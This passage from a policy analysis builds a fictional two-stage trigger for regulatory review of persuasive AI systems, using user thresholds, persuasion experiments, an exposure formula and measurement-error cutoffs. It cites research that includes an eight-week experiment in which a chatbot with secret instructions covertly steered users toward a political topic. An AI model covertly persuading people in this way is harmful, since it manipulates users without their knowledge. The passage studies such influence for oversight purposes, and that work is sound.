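- The duties should fall on the provider of the system. A newspaper or campaign that merely uses it should have nothing to file.
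- Where officials have discretion, they should choose most systems for review by lot, which makes it harder to single out critics.

Automatic release, one of these protections, will sometimes let a dangerous tool through. The protections also depend on courts and reviewers that can say no to the government. In a country without such courts and reviewers, even a trigger based only on user numbers would give the state a list of the services it had the most to gain from controlling.

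## A worked example: a trigger in two stages

After choosing indicators and tests, a regulator still has to combine them into one rule. In the example below, the rule's thresholds and the four systems are fictional, though real data exist for some of the quantities.

1. Stage one uses facts that a provider can look up in an afternoon. A system goes on to stage two if it has more than 1 million monthly users, if its provider sells it for political campaigning, or if it can message third parties at scale.
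2. Stage two is a persuasion experiment with a neutral chat as the control. The provider must undergo a full review if the system shifts opinion by more than 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

California's AI Transparency Act, which requires providers to mark AI-made images, video and audio, originally had a similar user threshold. It applied only to systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. The state dropped that threshold on 30 September 2026, weeks after the act took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A California Assembly analysis describes the change as extending the act to all generative AI systems. Covering every system may be reasonable for marking files, which software can do automatically. But a persuasion experiment needs as many volunteers for a service with 2,000 users as for one with 20 million,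 so stage one should exempt most small services.

### A yardstick for the rule

To judge whether the rule picks the right systems, the regulator needs a measure of influence that is separate from the rule. One candidate is exposure:

$$X = N \times s \times d \times l$$

Here $N$ is the number of people the system reaches, $s$ the share of them it addresses on public matters, $d$ the average shift in points, and $l$ the share of the shift that lasts. The result is in person-points, where one person-point is a lasting one-point shift in one person's opinion.

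The formula follows an argument by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They point out that people must receive a message before they can accept it, and that most experiments measure only acceptance. Receiving can be the harder part. They ran an advertisement through Meta, Facebook's parent company, offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, only 73 wrote at least two messages.

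The example sets $l$ at 0.4 for every system. In the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found a similar decline on one question about immigration, from about 13 percentage points to about 5 in five weeks.

| System | People reached | Share addressed on public matters | Shift | Exposure in person-points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
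| General chatbot | 20 million | 5% | 6 points | 2.4 million |
| Campaign tool with 300 clients | 4 million | 100% | 2 points | 3.2 million |
| Companion app | 800,000 | 20% | 8 points | 512,000 |
| Coding assistant | 5 million | 0.1% | 6 points | 12,000 |

The chatbot talks to 1 million people about public matters and shifts their opinions by an average of 6 points. Forty percent of that shift lasts, which gives a total of 2.4 million person-points.

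### Where the rule goes wrong

| System | Stage one | Stage two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Goes on, because of its users | Above 5 points | Review |
| Campaign tool | Goes on, because of its purpose and messaging | Below 5 points | No review |
| Companion app | Stops here | No test | No review |
| Coding assistant | Goes on, because of its users | Above 5 points | Review |

The campaign tool has the largest exposure of the four but escapes review. Stage one works as intended, because the tool's purpose and its messaging function each send it to stage two, even though it has only 300 users if we count just the paying clients. At stage two it scores 2 points, perhaps because it sends short texts that people read in seconds.

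A threshold based only on the size of the shift leaves out most of the differences between these systems. The shift varies fourfold among them, while the number of people reached varies 25-fold and the share addressed on public matters varies a thousandfold. The figures are fictional, but the pattern is realistic. In their comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each viewer.

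The companion app produces the largest shift, but it has 200,000 users too few to be tested, so improving the experiment would not help. The coding assistant presumably runs on a model much like the chatbot's and is just as persuasive when testers tell it to argue about politics. Its provider therefore faces a full review, even though the assistant has one two-hundredth of the chatbot's exposure.

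If the aim is to review the first three systems and leave the coding assistant alone, the rule gets one of the four right.

### Adding measurement error

So far the example has assumed that the experiment gives the exact shift. Suppose instead that its standard error is 1 point, which takes about 1,250 volunteers per group under the assumptions used earlier for sample sizes. If the true shift is $\mu$ and the rule requires a review when the estimate exceeds a cutoff $c$, the probability of a review is

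$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu}{1}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and the 1 is the standard error. A system with a true shift of 6 points will test below 5 about 16 percent of the time.

The regulator can move the cutoff to allow for this. It can require the estimate minus 1.64 standard errors to exceed 5, which raises the cutoff to 6.64, or require only that the estimate plus 1.64 standard errors exceed 5, which lowers it to 3.36.

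| True shift | Estimate alone above 5 | Estimate minus 1.64 errors above 5 | Estimate plus 1.64 errors above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.1% | Almost never | 9% |
| 3 points | 2% | Almost never | 36% |
| 6 points | 84% | 26% | Over 99% |
| 8 points | Over 99% | 91% | Almost always |

The demanding version triggers review of a 6-point system only about one time in four. The lenient version almost always does, but it also triggers review of a 3-point system more than a third of the time.

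Engineers and inspectors face the same choice whenever they test a product against a limit. JCGM (2012), a guide by an international committee on measurement, explains that moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. In one of its examples, police enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2 percent. To be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the radar shows about 107 km/h or more.

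A speeding ticket is a penalty, so the driver should get the benefit of the doubt. A review is closer to a request for more information, so the lenient version suits it better, provided the regulator can easily correct its false alarms. JCGM also gives an example of how to do that, in which a laboratory runs a confirmation test when a screening test suggests that an animal has too much of a banned growth promoter.

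A provider could have the same option. If its system exceeds the lenient cutoff, it can accept the review or pay for a second, independent experiment with four times as many volunteers. The larger sample halves the standard error to 0.5 points and raises the cutoff to 4.18. A 3-point system would then exceed the cutoff in both experiments only about 0.3 percent of the time, while a 6-point system would still go to review more than 99 percent of the time. However, the second experiment needs about 5,000 people per group, and more than a third of the providers with 3-point systems would have to pay for it or accept a review they don't need.

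### The revised rule

These failures call for changes to both stages. In stage one, a system goes on if it meets any of four conditions:

- it has more than 1 million monthly users;
- it is a companion service with more than 100,000 monthly users;
- its provider sells it for political campaigning;
- it can message more than 50,000 people a month who have not asked to hear from it.

The number in the second condition comes from China's 2026 rules on companion AI, as Latham & Watkins summarise them. The fourth condition replaces the phrase "at scale", which a provider and a regulator could read differently.

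A provider would be exempt from stage two if its system addressed fewer than 50,000 people a month on public matters. An outside auditor would determine the number from a random sample of accounts. The coding assistant addresses 5,000, so its provider would be exempt. The exemption would end if the number reached 50,000, because the assistant would be just as persuasive if people started asking it about politics.

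Stage two now has two lines, and crossing either leads to a review. The shift line stays at 5 points, with the lenient cutoff and the option of a second experiment. The new exposure line is at 1 million person-points.

| System | Stage one | Shift line | Exposure line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Goes on | Above | Above | Review |
| Campaign tool | Goes on | Below | Above | Review |
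| Companion app | Goes on | Above | Below | Review |
| Coding assistant | Exempt | No test | No test | No review |

All four results are now right if the experiments give the true shifts. With measurement error, the exposure line is much less reliable than the shift line. Because the campaign tool reaches 4 million people, each point of shift adds 1.6 million person-points, and the exposure line corresponds to a shift of only 0.625 points. A shift that small is hard to distinguish from zero in an experiment with a standard error of 1 point. If the regulator uses the estimate alone, it will send the tool to review about 92 percent of the time, but it will also send 27 percent of equally large tools that have no effect.

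Adding 1.64 standard errors to the estimate would make this far worse by sending about 84 percent of the useless tools to review. The exposure line should therefore use the estimate alone. Even so, reliably detecting a shift of 0.625 points takes about 25,000 people per group, or roughly 9,000 if researchers adjust for starting ratings. A regulator who can't fund a study that large has to accept some needless reviews of the largest campaign tools.

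### Splitting the chatbot into 21 brands

Suppose the chatbot's provider now splits it into 21 brands with different names and colours, each with about 952,000 users, just under 1 million. Under the original rule, every brand would stop at stage one, and the provider would avoid the experiment without making the system any less persuasive.

The regulator can close this gap by adding up the users of related services, as described earlier. The brands together then have 20 million users again and go on to stage two. The rule also has to use the group's total for the exemption and the exposure line. Each brand addresses only about 47,600 people on public matters, so all 21 would qualify for the exemption if the auditor checked them one by one. Each also has an exposure of only about 114,000 person-points.

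Some people may use several brands, but even if everyone used three of them, the group would still have about 6.7 million different users.

The provider might also give some brands more persuasive instructions than others and offer the regulator the least persuasive one for testing. The regulator should choose the brand at random, or test several. Twenty-one independent companies that license the same model would be harder to deal with, because they aren't related services in the usual sense. The rule would have to add up users by model and make the model's developer responsible, or the regulator would have to use its power to call the system in.

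### What the example leaves out

The example does not define "public matters", and the definition could change the chatbot's exposure more than tenfold. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites Anthropic figures showing that, in one week in September 2026, 0.51 percent of US conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting, while 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. Replacing 5 percent with the narrower figure lowers the chatbot's exposure to about 245,000 person-points, less than half the companion app's.

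The date of the audit also matters, because a provider that could choose the month would choose one with little political conversation. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations in April and May 2026, and that a primary election in May raised a state's share by about 20 percent.

These are also shares of conversations, whereas the formula needs a share of people, and the two can differ greatly. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot with secret instructions brought up universal basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, but 60 percent of the people assigned to it came across the subject at least once. The auditor therefore has to sample accounts over a whole month, because a sample of single conversations would leave out most of the people whom a chatbot addresses only now and then.

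The shift in the formula comes from an experiment that instructs the system to persuade, so the actual effect may be far smaller. In the eight-week experiment, secret persuasion moved the people who received it by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 0.36 produced by one openly persuasive conversation. Applying the same ratio would reduce the chatbot's exposure from 2.4 million to about 450,000 person-points.

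Nobody knows the right discount for other systems. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a campaign video's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to YouTube advertising. The median answer was 14 percent, but answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Exposure is therefore more useful for ranking systems than for predicting how many opinions will change, and the ranking could also be wrong if the discount differs between systems.

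The campaign tool's place at the top also depends on whom the experiment includes. The figure of 3.2 million is correct if the 2-point shift is an average over everyone who gets a message, including people who delete it unread. But if testers measured the shift only among people who replied, and people replied as rarely as they did to Chen and colleagues' advertisement, the exposure would be about 28,000. For a messaging tool, testers should randomly assign people to receive the message or not, and then question everyone in both groups.

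The formula assumes that exposure adds up steadily, which may not be true either. The eight-week study grouped participants by how often their earlier conversations would have given the chatbot a chance to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third were no more persuaded.

A single figure for how long the shift lasts also ignores differences between systems. The effect of one conversation mostly fades within months, but a companion app that returns to the same subject every evening might sustain the whole shift. With $l$ at 1, the app's exposure would be 1.28 million person-points, enough to cross the exposure line as well.

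Person-points also give equal weight to a small shift in many people and a large shift in a few, and they don't reflect where those people live. A tool that moves 30,000 voters by 10 points in one closely fought district has an exposure of only 120,000, although it might decide who wins the seat. A lower exposure line for tools that target a single district would address this, but it would also mean more reviews of small local campaigns.

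The largest omission is mobilization. A tool that brings a party's supporters onto the streets without changing their minds would score zero on both lines, so stage two would also need a mobilization test like those described earlier. The regulator couldn't multiply the test's result by the number of people reached, because whether people join a march depends on how many others are going.
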